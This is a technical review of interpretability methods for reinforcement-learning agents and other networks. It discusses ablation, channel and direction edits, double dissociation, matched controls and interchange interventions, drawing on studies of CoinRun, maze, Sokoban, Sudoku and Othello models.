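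Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart. Their evidence compares agents trained on different tasks, so it is not a true double dissociation, which would compare two functions of one network. The balancing agent might keep working after damage to its first layer simply because its task relies less on that layer. Both layers also use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity as a whole, so zeroing neurons in the first layer can change the scale of every signal in the second.

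Some ablations had no effect and some raised the return, even with 30% of a layer removed. In the first layer of the cart swing-up agent, most blocks of 20 neurons could be removed without much loss of performance, but removing neurons 100–119 or 270–289 made the agent fail. These blocks may contain something important, but the study ablated blocks only by setting their neurons to zero, and a block of neurons that are always highly active would also stand out under that test.

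The recordings show why it is hard to tell from the return alone what caused a failure. Two ablations each halved the return in the cart swing-up task. After the first-layer ablation, the agent repeatedly swung the pole up, held it briefly and dropped it. After the second-layer ablation, it balanced the pole briefly and then dropped it, and the pole spun at high speed until the episode ended. The second layer's activity circled and never returned to its usual path. The ablated neurons may be needed to stop a spinning pole, or the intact agent may not have been able to stop it either. Starting the intact agent with the pole already spinning would help decide between these explanations.

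In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) ablated neurons by holding their activity at its mean instead of at zero. Their simulated rat has a recurrent network, which carries activity from one moment to the next. A *core* layer learns to predict value, and *policy* layers produce the movements. In one task, the rat has to touch an orb twice, 800 milliseconds apart. One trained rat typically reached the orb by rearing up, and another by a spinning jump. The researchers ablated the neurons whose activity changed most during these movements.

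Holding 64 neurons in the final policy layer at their mean activation disrupted the spinning jump. When neurons in the core were held at their mean instead, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. These results are more informative than a lower score because they show which part of the behaviour failed. The two layers seem to have different roles, but this is partly by design, since only the value objective trains the core, and the policy layers receive signals about the body's position that bypass it. The experiment gives no evidence about single neurons, because 64 neurons is half of the policy layer.

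Merel and colleagues also tested whether a pattern of activity was sufficient to produce a behavior. They recorded the average activity during a spin and wrote it into the network while the rat was doing something else. This sometimes made the rat spin, depending on its posture and what it was doing. Stimulation worked more reliably in layers closer to the output, while stimulating the core rarely produced a spin but occasionally caused a dash. The results suggest that activity in the policy layers can produce a movement, but only when the rest of the network and the body are in a suitable state.

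### Frequency of use and importance

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, found that how often an agent uses a unit can be a poor guide to which units to study first, although researchers often start with the most used. The study sorted the activity of a trained agent's encoder into 64 clusters, called concepts, and trained a new policy whose only input is the current concept. On a 7 × 7 Go board, this policy won every game against a standard Go program. Pravetz then replaced its moves with random legal ones whenever a particular concept was active.

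| Concept | Share of states | Win rate after ablation | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 48.2 |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% | 7.2 |

C47 is active more than twice as often as C16, yet ablating it reduces performance only about a fifth as much. C29 is active in far fewer states than C47, but ablating it reduces performance by exactly the same amount. The simplest explanation is that a random move is much worse in some positions than in others. If so, the experiment measures how much the choice of move matters in the positions where each is active, and it would give a similar result for any policy that plays well in them.

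In a separate test, giving the concept policy a different concept changed its move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. Pravetz takes this as evidence that the concepts drive behaviour. They must drive the concept policy, because they are its only input, but the original agent never used them. The clusters are also unstable. Repeating the clustering from different random starts gave groupings with an adjusted Rand index of only 0.214, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. On Breakout, a PPO agent scored 15.1 points per life, but the concept policy derived from it scored 0.3, the same as random play, because the clusters did not preserve the information about the ball's movement that the agent needs.

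## Channels and directions in game-playing agents

The parts of game-playing agents with the most convincing labels are in convolutional layers. In three games, researchers found channels or directions with a recognisable meaning, and when they changed them, the agent's behaviour changed roughly as expected from the label. All of these agents learned by actor-critic methods, such as PPO, which train a policy with the help of a value estimate, and none is a DQN.

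### What a shared filter favours

All the neurons in a channel apply the same filter at different positions, so if the filter detects coins, the channel is a map of where the coins are. In a DQN's third convolutional layer, one filter of 576 weights produces a map of 49 neurons. A similar map in the dense layer would need 49 neurons with 3,136 weights each, or 153,664 in total, and training would have to adjust each neuron's weights separately.

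Sharing a filter therefore makes a map a natural unit, but the map need not be a single channel. As with a DQN's readout, multiplying the list of channel activities $h$ by the same invertible matrix $M$ at every position makes no difference if the next layer's filters, $K$, change to match:

$$K * h = (KM^{-1}) * (Mh)$$

A weighted combination of channels, with the same weights at every position, is as good a spatial map as a single channel. Any reason to prefer single channels must therefore come from the ReLU, as explained earlier.

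Even with a shared filter, a map can also mean different things at different positions. CoinRun shows the agent's speed as shaded squares in the top-left corner of the screen. One direction in the CoinRun agent responds strongly to both coins and a white speed square. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so later layers can use position to distinguish the two. Atari games also display the score in a fixed place, so a DQN's channels could have similar double meanings.

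### Making the CoinRun agent miss buzzsaws

In CoinRun, the agent has to reach a coin while avoiding buzzsaws and moving enemies, in levels that the game generates at random. The researchers who trained the agent with PPO studied the third of its five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. They proceeded as follows:

1. Estimate how much each neuron in the layer contributes to the value output, over a few thousand frames. If $A$ is the layer's activity and $F$ is the part of the network from there to the value output, the contributions are $\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\,d\alpha\right)\odot A$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They add up to $F(A) - F(0)$.
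2. Put the contributions in a table with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. Approximate the table as a sum of a few patterns that have no negative entries (non-negative matrix factorisation). Each pattern gives one weight per channel, so it is a direction.
3. Label each direction by looking at the parts of frames where it is most active.
4. To remove a direction $v$, multiply the next layer's weights by $P = I - vv^\top/\lVert v\rVert^2$ at every position, so that activity along $v$ has no effect.

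The table shows how often the agent failed a level, by cause, in 10,000 levels for each network.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| "buzzsaw" direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| "enemy moving left" direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

These results are good evidence that the two directions are separable. Each edit removes one direction from the same layer, so each serves as an equal-sized control for the other, and their effects hardly overlap. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right may follow from what the label means, since enemies can turn round. The researchers found the directions through the value output, but the edits changed how the agent played, so the policy must use these directions too. They did not report the same test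 on random directions or on the directions they found harder to label.

The network also represents buzzsaws outside the "buzzsaw" direction. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them. Removing the direction produced only about 39% of the increase in buzzsaw failures that invisibility caused, and repeating the procedure could not raise that share much above 50% without harming the agent's other abilities.

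Each direction had nearly all its weight on one channel, so removing a direction was almost the same as deleting a channel. This suggests that the channels themselves are good units in this layer. However, the method is biased towards that result, because the patterns have no negative entries and the factorisation therefore could not have found a direction such as the difference between two channels.

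### Redirecting the maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that other researchers had trained with PPO to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 neurons. Mini and colleagues looked at the activity for different cheese positions and picked out 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese. They then set just one of the layer's 32,768 neurons, in channel 55 (one of the 11), to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze.

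To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each step on the direct path to a square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they set the matching neuron to +1.0 in all 11 channels. Putting cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

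The edit shows that later layers use channel 55, but it doesn't show that the channel is the unit of computation. Suppose the next layer reads the cheese's position along a direction $v$ that combines all 11 channels. Adding 5.5 to one neuron in channel 55 changes that reading by $5.5\,v_{55}$, so a large enough edit to one channel can redirect the agent even if the channel is only part of a joint code. Mini and colleagues also chose the size of the edit for its effect.

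Their resampling experiment tests the label better. They replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity from another maze. If the channels encode only the cheese's position, this should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. At squares where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide, the most probable action changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was somewhere else.

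They also compared the 11 channels with 11 randomly chosen others. The table gives the change in action probabilities, averaged over all the free squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 labelled channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Resampling has a larger effect when the cheese's position differs for the labelled channels, but not for another set of the same number of channels, which supports the label. But the effect is still 0.88 when the position is the same, 70% of the 1.26 when it differs, so by this measure most of the effect does not depend on where the cheese is. The contrast may be weaker here than at the dividing squares because the average includes many squares where the cheese hardly matters to the choice of action. "Tracks the cheese" is a partly correct label for the set,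 and the experiment provides little evidence about any one of the 11 channels.

Mini and colleagues also changed the whole layer along one direction. They subtracted the layer's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Removing this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. It therefore encodes cheese at a particular position rather than cheese in general, as one would expect if the network stores the cheese's position as a map.

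### Reading and changing a Sokoban agent's plan

In the puzzle Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent with a recurrent convolutional network called a DRC. This network has three layers of 32 channels and runs through them three times before each move. Each position in a layer corresponds to one square of the board.

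Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are classifiers that make predictions from a weighted sum of a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Probes given only the 32 channels at that square did nearly as well as probes also given the eight neighbouring squares, so the information is local. Probes given the board instead of the network's activity did much worse. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the probes' predictions improved as the network kept running, as expected if the network was refining a plan.

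Geiger and colleagues point out that a successful probe does not guarantee that the network uses what the probe finds. Bush and colleagues therefore added the probes' weight vectors to the activity at chosen squares. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, added the vector for "never" along the short route, and added the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random vectors of similar length.

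| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent's | from probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| agent's | random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| box's | from probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| box's | random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly work better than random vectors that make a change of roughly the same size, but the random vectors did surprisingly well. For the agent's route in layer 3, the five sets of random vectors averaged 27.8% success, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Success rates can't be negative, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than 60% of the levels. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Vectors from a probe for some unrelated property would have been a stricter control.

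These experiments treat a direction across 32 channels as the unit of computation. They would have given the same results if the probe's weights on all but one or two of those channels had been irrelevant.

### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined each channel of another DRC, trained with an actor-critic method called V-trace. They labeled 59 of the 96 channels as path-related. For example, a "box right" channel is active at squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Other path channels represent the agent's own path or combine several directions. The remaining 37 channels include some for the next move, some for the targets' positions, and 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

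To test the grouping, they erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute its activity from the current screen. This keeps the activity closer to normal than zeroing the channel would. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 others lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still lowered the share by 41.3%. This supports the label for the group. But the test only covers memory, so it could miss a channel that is essential to the agent if the network recomputes that channel at every step.

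Taufeeque and colleagues then edited channels to make the agent choose a different action, and compared this with edits based on probes from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). That paper had used a more precise edit than adding the probe's vector and found it necessary for hard levels.

| What they edited | Success in changing the action |
|---|---|
| channels for the next move, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
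| channels for the next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| box-path channels | 86.3% |
| agent-path channels | 53.2% |
| probe direction for box paths | 82.5% |
| probe direction for agent paths | 20.7% |

They conclude that the probes mix useful channels with others that are merely correlated with the plan. The difference is large for the agent's path but small for the box's path, where the margins of error overlap (±2.1 and ±2.5 points). Editing several channels may also be a bigger change than editing along one probe direction, and the comparison doesn't correct for this. It would be fairer to compare the labelled channels with other directions of equal length, including mixtures of the same channels. The near-perfect scores at the top are less informative, because the final dense layer uses those channels to select the action.

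The best argument for treating channels as units of computation comes from the weights between them, because these can explain how the network builds a plan, while a probe can only find the plan. In a row of squares with a box on the first and a target further right, the "box right" channel starts at (1, 0, 0, 0). A filter that copies each value one square to the right gives (1, 1, 0, 0), then (1, 1, 1, 0), and the path grows towards the target. Taufeeque and colleagues found filters that do roughly this, and others that extend paths backwards from the targets or around corners. Walls produce negative activity, which the same filters carry back along a path that leads nowhere, so the path disappears.

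The researchers also tested predictions of this account. On larger boards, the activity faded before a path was complete. Multiplying the weights that update the network's state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide instead of 15. Scaling only the path channels' filters worked less well, which suggests that the other channels also help to sustain the plan. In another test, on a single level designed for the purpose, the researchers removed the weights between "box down" and "box right". Two competing routes then stayed active, when normally one would have suppressed the other.

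The DRC's nonlinear gates act on each channel separately, which favours the channel axes as a ReLU does and is a good reason for these channels to be units in their own right. The network's encoder has no nonlinearity, and Taufeeque and colleagues had to combine its weights with those of the next layer before they could interpret them. They also searched automatically for path channels in four more networks trained from different random starts, and found about 26 box-path channels and 7 agent-path channels in each. The method accepted a channel only if it predicted future moves by itself with an AUC above 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If the plan were spread evenly over many channels, single channels would be unlikely to pass this test, though the researchers did not check how often random mixtures of channels would pass.

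A direction of movement can have up to six box channels, some for the next ten or so steps and others for later ones, so the plan is spread over several channels with similar labels. A 17-variable description of the board and the future moves matched the box-path channels with an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.40 for the channels with no label. Taufeeque and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, since a linear fit can't capture rejected plans or gradual changes. They also say they can't explain some of the agent's behaviour, such as how it decides when to switch boxes.

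### Q-learning agents

Comparable work on agents that learn Q-values appears scarce. *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018) replaces the usual network with one that is easier to study, so its results don't show how an ordinary DQN's channels work. In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) fit a separate linear or quadratic model that estimates value from the features of a simple taxi game, and use it to guide training. They interpret that model's weights, not a DQN's hidden neurons.

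Taufeeque and colleagues think that the Sokoban agent's path channels resemble Q-values, because targets make a move's activity more positive, obstacles make it more negative, and the agent makes the move with the strongest activity. But the activity does not measure future reward. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, yet when the researchers gave it two partly built routes that were equally close to completion, it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one. A DQN's training target would penalise the longer route directly, so a DQN may learn a different encoding.

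How readable a network's channels are depends on the game as well as the training method. The CoinRun researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and judged what share of each agent's directions they could interpret. The share rose from 20% to 84% with more levels, averaged over two agents and two judges, though the judges were not fully blind to the number of levels. The researchers suggest that varied levels force a network to learn general features, but they call this explanation highly unproven. If they are right, a DQN trained on one Atari game with the same few levels is less likely to have readable channels than any of these agents.

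A DQN's third convolutional layer could still have such channels, and an experimenter could edit one of the 49 neurons in a map, just as Mini and colleagues did. The dense layer has no maps. Its 512 neurons share no filter and have no positions, so the architecture doesn't indicate which of them belong together. The CoinRun and Sokoban agents also have dense layers between their convolutional layers and outputs, but the labelled parts are all in the convolutional layers.

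## Tests that tell individual units from a distributed code

To find the units of a DQN's dense layer, an experimenter has to divide the layer in several ways and compare what happens after removing each kind of part. The table lists what five hypotheses predict for an agent with two functions, A and B. A matched random set is a set of randomly selected parts, equal in size to the chosen set.

| Hypothesis | Ablating one neuron | Ablating several parts together | Matched random sets | Double dissociation | Swapping activity between states |
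|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| single neurons | harms A or B, not both | more harm to the same function | little harm | with sets of neurons | a few neurons transfer A's information alone |
| SAE features | slight harm to both | features for A harm only A | little harm | with SAE features but not neurons | a few SAE features transfer A's information alone |
| rotated subspaces | slight harm to both | sets of neurons harm both, a whole subspace harms one | harm to both, if any | only after a rotation or another linear map | one subspace transfers A's information alone |
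| redundant code | almost no harm | far more harm than the single ablations add up to | little harm, unless the set includes every copy | only with complete sets of copies | one copy transfers little, all of them transfer A's information |
| no separable parts | slight harm to both | growing harm to both | as much harm as the chosen sets | none | nothing transfers A's information without B's |

The hypotheses overlap. A single neuron is a special case of a subspace, so a good search over subspaces should do at least as well as a search over neurons. Finding separable subspaces is evidence for a rotated code only if sets of neurons fail the same test. A network may also have redundant copies of either a neuron or a subspace.

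### Double dissociation

Suppose removing some neurons makes a Ms. Pacman agent worse at avoiding ghosts but not at finding power-ups. This might only mean that avoiding ghosts is harder, so any damage affects it first. But if removing a different set of neurons makes the agent worse at finding power-ups and not at avoiding ghosts, a difference in difficulty can't explain both results. This pattern is called a double dissociation.

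Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, developed a version of this test that works for both neurons and subspaces. They multiply a layer's activity $h$ by an invertible matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first block should contain what function A needs and the second what function B needs. The third, the residual, holds everything else. To remove A, they set $z_A$ to zero and multiply by $Q^{-1}$, which turns the blocks back into neuron activities. They compare three families of matrices, each of which includes the one before it:

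- A *permutation* only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- An *orthogonal* matrix rotates the axes, so each block is a subspace perpendicular to the others.
- An *invertible* matrix can also stretch and shear, so the subspaces can meet at any angle. A limit on its condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, stops it from distorting the space too much.

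The family of invertible maps matters when a network stores two quantities along directions that aren't perpendicular. Suppose $x$ lies along (1, 0) and $y$ along (½, √3/2), 60° apart. With $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, the activity is (4, 1.73). An invertible map can give each quantity its own axis, which no rotation can do. Setting the new coordinate for $x$ to zero and mapping back leaves (1, 1.73), the contribution of $y$.

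For recurrent networks trained on several tasks, the procedure is as follows:

1. Record the hidden activity on trials of both tasks.
2. Rank the neurons by how much more their activity varies in one task than in the other, $(\mathrm{Var}_A - \mathrm{Var}_B)/(\mathrm{Var}_A + \mathrm{Var}_B)$. The neurons at the two ends of the ranking form the starting blocks.
3. Train $Q$ together with two new linear readouts, one for each block, so that each block is enough to produce the correct answers for its task. The network's own weights stay fixed.
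4. Every 100 rounds of training, estimate how well the blocks dissociate, and keep the best version.
5. Run the network on 500 new trials of each task, with one block set to zero at every time step.

Training a permutation directly is difficult, so Saha and colleagues train a smooth approximation, then round it to the nearest permutation.

### The dissociation index

Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the falls in accuracy on tasks A and B after removing each task's own block, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ the collateral falls after removing the other task's block. Saha and colleagues define a double dissociation index, which equals

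$$\text{DDI} = \min(f_A, f_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)$$

or zero if this difference is negative.

It subtracts the worse of the two side effects from the weaker of the two intended effects. One of the experiments provides data for calculating it. A network of 256 neurons receives noisy signals about motion and colour, along with a cue for which one to report. The table shows the average accuracy of ten such networks.

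| Block removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended effects are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or 0.278. An ablation that reduced both tasks to guessing and had no side effects would score only about 0.37, because each question has two answers and guessing is right half the time, so 0.278 is higher than it looks. Removing the residual lowers accuracy by about 15 points on both tasks, so the two blocks do not contain everything the network uses.

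These blocks come from an invertible matrix. Sets of neurons and rotated subspaces had an index near zero at every size tested, from 2 to 50 dimensions.

A direction that predicts a quantity well may be the wrong one to ablate. In the same networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion signal with an $R^2$ of 0.77, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point. From that result alone, an experimenter might have wrongly concluded that the network ignores motion.

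### Neurons and subspaces in recurrent networks

In the main experiment, each network has 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks. The Anti task requires the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the DM1 task requires it to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks use the softplus nonlinearity, $\log(1+e^x)$, which is a smooth version of the ReLU, and others use tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. The table gives the index for separating Anti from DM1.

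| Parts removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| neurons ranked by variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| best reassignment of neurons (permutation) | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| subspaces after an invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks match the predictions for rotated subspaces, while in the softplus networks sets of neurons already separate the tasks well. So the nonlinearity can determine whether neurons are good units, even when the tasks are the same. The zero for tanh neurons means that ablating them had side effects at least as large as the intended effects. A perfectly redundant code would also score zero, because removing one copy harms neither task, so experimenters should report all four drops in accuracy along with the index.

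Two features of the procedure favour the more flexible maps. Step 4 keeps the version that dissociates best, and a larger family offers more versions to choose from. A rotation of 256 neurons has 32,640 free parameters, and an invertible matrix has 65,536. The figures for invertible maps are also the best from all the dimensions and limits that Saha and colleagues tried. They therefore checked whether flexibility alone could produce a dissociation:

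- When one task included most of the other's computation, or shared its core with it, the index for the best invertible map never exceeded 0.052.
- In the motion and colour networks, learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009.
- Refitting the maps to shuffled answers gave an average of 0.010.

These are convincing controls, though the last two come from the motion and colour networks and not from those in the table.

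A DQN's neurons may not separate functions as well as the softplus neurons in the recurrent networks, even though ReLU is closer to softplus than to tanh. The recurrent networks were trained on correct answers rather than rewards, and a special input indicated which task to do, so a softplus neuron could stay almost silent throughout one task. Ms. Pacman has no such input, and a ghost and a power-up can matter in the same frame.

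Using ReLUs also doesn't guarantee that individual neurons will separate different kinds of information. Saha and colleagues split the activity of image classifiers into a block for content (what a picture shows) and a block for style. They compared how often an image's nearest neighbours in each block shared its content or style, expressing the result as a ratio where 1 means no separation. In VGG-16, a convolutional network with ReLUs, splitting by neurons gave ratios of 2.1 for style and 0.9 for content, while splitting with invertible maps gave 11.1 and 3.8. In the ResNet family, which also uses ReLUs, style separated poorly with every kind of map. These comparisons show what the blocks contain, but without ablation they don't show whether the classifier uses them.

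### Controls that match the label

A label is usually more specific than "this part serves function A", and the best control changes only what the label mentions. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found a particularly good control in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next entry in worked Sudoku solutions. Of the 3,456 neurons in its final block, they picked out 91 that were each much more active when a particular cell had only one possible digit left. Each of the 81 cells had one or two such neurons.

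They then took 1,000 boards on which two cells were in this situation, identified the cell the model was about to fill, and set that cell's neurons to their average activity. The score for the correct entry in that cell fell by 11.4, and its probability fell by 0.59, but the score for the other cell's correct entry rose by 0.66. If the ablation had just damaged the model's ability to play Sudoku, both scores should have fallen. The researchers chose the neurons by their activity, not by the effect of ablating them, so the selection did not guarantee this result.

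Before the final block, the correct digit already had the highest score of the nine in 98.8% of cases. A cell's neuron raises the scores of all nine digits by about the same amount, so it does not determine which digit goes in the cell. "This cell is ready to fill" is therefore an accurate label for the neuron.

This is some of the clearest evidence for single neurons as units, but the task makes it easier for such neurons to develop. The model has nine outputs for each cell, so one neuron can promote a cell by feeding into its nine outputs. A DQN has no separate output for a behavior such as avoiding the ghost.

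Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used a similar control on a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. For each neuron, they fitted a short decision tree to predict its activity from the contents of the board. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

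In Othello, a move can be legal along a diagonal, a row or a column. For each square, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one straight, at equal distances from the centre. They zeroed the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared positions with only that pattern to positions with only the other. The table gives averages for the 48 squares outside the centre.

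| Effect on the legal square | Matching pattern present | Other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| fall in score | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The labels predict where the damage will be greatest, but the result is weaker than for Sudoku. Singh and colleagues describe the effect as 5 to 10 times stronger for the matching pattern, which is roughly right for the last two rows, but the average fall in probability is only twice as large. They also left out the 12 squares nearest the centre after seeing poor results there. With all 60 squares, the figures in the third row are 28.7% and 9.4%. In most positions with the matching pattern, the model still gave the square more than a tenth of its original probability, so other parts of the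 network must also recognise these moves.

In the study, a linear probe could read the contents of each square from the model's activity with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activity, a new probe reached only 33%, which is chance. So the model has no second linear code for the board, but several neurons could still carry copies of the same information. If two neurons both equal $x$, the activity is $(x, x)$, and a probe will typically read along (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves (0, 0), so a new probe can't recover $x$, even though either neuron alone would have been enough. Only ablating the neurons separately and together can reveal this kind of redundancy.

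### Random sets and stronger baselines

Researchers most often compare selected neurons with random sets, but this can be too weak a test. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied a language model that had learned to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the activity that passes from layer to layer. They trained a small network to predict from this activity whether the model would answer correctly, and called the 1% of coordinates with the largest weights in that network "value neurons". The model's normal accuracy on a set of mathematical problems was 75.2%. The table shows its accuracy after they zeroed 1% of the coordinates in one layer.

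| Coordinates set to zero | Average over layers 2–5 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| value neurons | 20.3% | 13.6% |
| random | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| chosen by a next-word predictor | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| largest weights | 71.6% | 61.6% |
| chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% | 48.2% |

In layer 3, zeroing the coordinates chosen by the pruning method Wanda reduced performance by 27 points, although nobody had labelled them "value". So if zeroing a labelled set does more harm than zeroing a random one, that is weak evidence that the label is right. Zeroing the value neurons did much more harm than zeroing any of the alternatives, so they are important to the model.

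The harm from zeroing the selected neurons does not establish that they represent value. Xu and colleagues mention that these neurons may overlap with coordinates whose activity is unusually large, and zeroing those would disturb the network more. A better baseline would be to zero other coordinates with activity of the same size. Zeroing coordinates selected by the same rule in the next-word predictor, which had the same design, did no harm. This is some evidence that the rule does not generally favor important coordinates.

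Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered accuracy by 16 to 40 points on three reasoning tests, while accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by +3.6 and −3.0 points. This is a single dissociation, and the tests differ in more than how much they rely on value. A mathematical solution has many steps that can each go wrong, while a factual answer may be only a few words long. The case would be stronger if zeroing another set of neurons harmed recall but not reasoning. The researchers call their ablation results preliminary.

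### Interchange interventions and alignment search

Ablation removes a piece of information, while an *interchange intervention* replaces it with a different value. The experimenter runs the network on a base state and a source state, copies one part's activity from the source run into the base run, lets the rest of the network continue, and checks whether the output changes as the label predicts. Suppose the base state has a ghost on the right and the source state has one on the left. If the part encodes the ghost's side, the agent should now flee to the right, while still responding normally to everything else in the base state. Many kinds of damage could stop the agent from fleeing, but few would reverse its direction.

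Kniazev and Fijalkow ran a similar test on their Sudoku model. Linear probes had found directions that encode whether a digit is already present in a given row, column or box. For 300 boards, they copied the activity along three of these directions from the next board, where the model had just placed a digit. The model should then treat that digit as already placed. At layer 4, the edit lowered the score for the original move by about 25, from an average of 16.8, and the model preferred a different move in 99.7% of cases. The new move was legal on the original board 73% of the time, so the edit usually changed the choice without ruining the model's play. Making the same edit along the directions for an unrelated digit would be a useful control.

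When the right directions are unknown, *distributed alignment search* learns them. Let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, with $s$ the base state and $s'$ the source. The interchange replaces the layer's activity with

$$h^* = h(s) + RR^\top\big(h(s') - h(s)\big)$$

which copies the subspace from the source and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. Training then adjusts $R$, but not the network, until the outputs match the predictions of a high-level model with labelled variables. In the rotated two-neuron code, for example, this would find the diagonal direction for each quantity without any clue from the single neurons.

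Alignment search fits $R$ directly to the causal effect, so a successful interchange on the pairs used to train it shows little more than that the training worked. Saha and colleagues instead fit blocks that are enough to produce the right answers, then test them by ablation.

### How a fitted direction can create its own effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that intervening on a subspace can change the output as the label predicts even if the network does not normally use that subspace to compute the output. This can happen when the intervention combines a part of the network that carries the information but does not affect the output with a dormant pathway that can affect the output but does not normally carry the information.

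A layer with three neurons is enough to see how this works. Let $x$ be 3 when a ghost is on the right and 1 when it is on the left. The first and third neurons both equal $x$, and the second is always 5. "Left" leads "right" by $h_3 + 2h_2 - 12$, so the network ignores the first neuron. Now fit the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and copy it from the second state into the first:

| State | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Lead of "left" |
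|---|---|---|---|---|
| ghost on the right | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| ghost on the left | 1 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| ghost on the right, fitted direction copied from the other state | 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The agent now behaves exactly as if the ghost were on the left, but the third neuron, the only one that normally carries the ghost's position to the output, has not changed. The intervention took the difference between the states from the first neuron and wrote part of it into the second. Ablation has the same problem, because setting this direction to its average over the two states brings the lead to 0 in both, as if the agent had lost track of the ghost.

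This mistake is easy to make with the last hidden layer of a Ms. Pacman DQN. The layer has 512 neurons and feeds nine Q-values, so at least 503 of its dimensions have no effect on any Q-value. Those dimensions may still contain information about the screen that a fitted direction can pick up.

However, a direction should not be rejected just because it includes such dimensions. The direction $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$ also includes the unused first neuron, but copying it gives (1, 5, 1), which is the network's activity when the ghost is on the left. Makelov and colleagues likewise do not consider subspace interventions unfit for interpretability, and discuss what further evidence these interventions need. In the example, holding the second neuron at its usual value of 5 is enough to tell the two cases apart, because it removes the false effect and keeps the genuine one.

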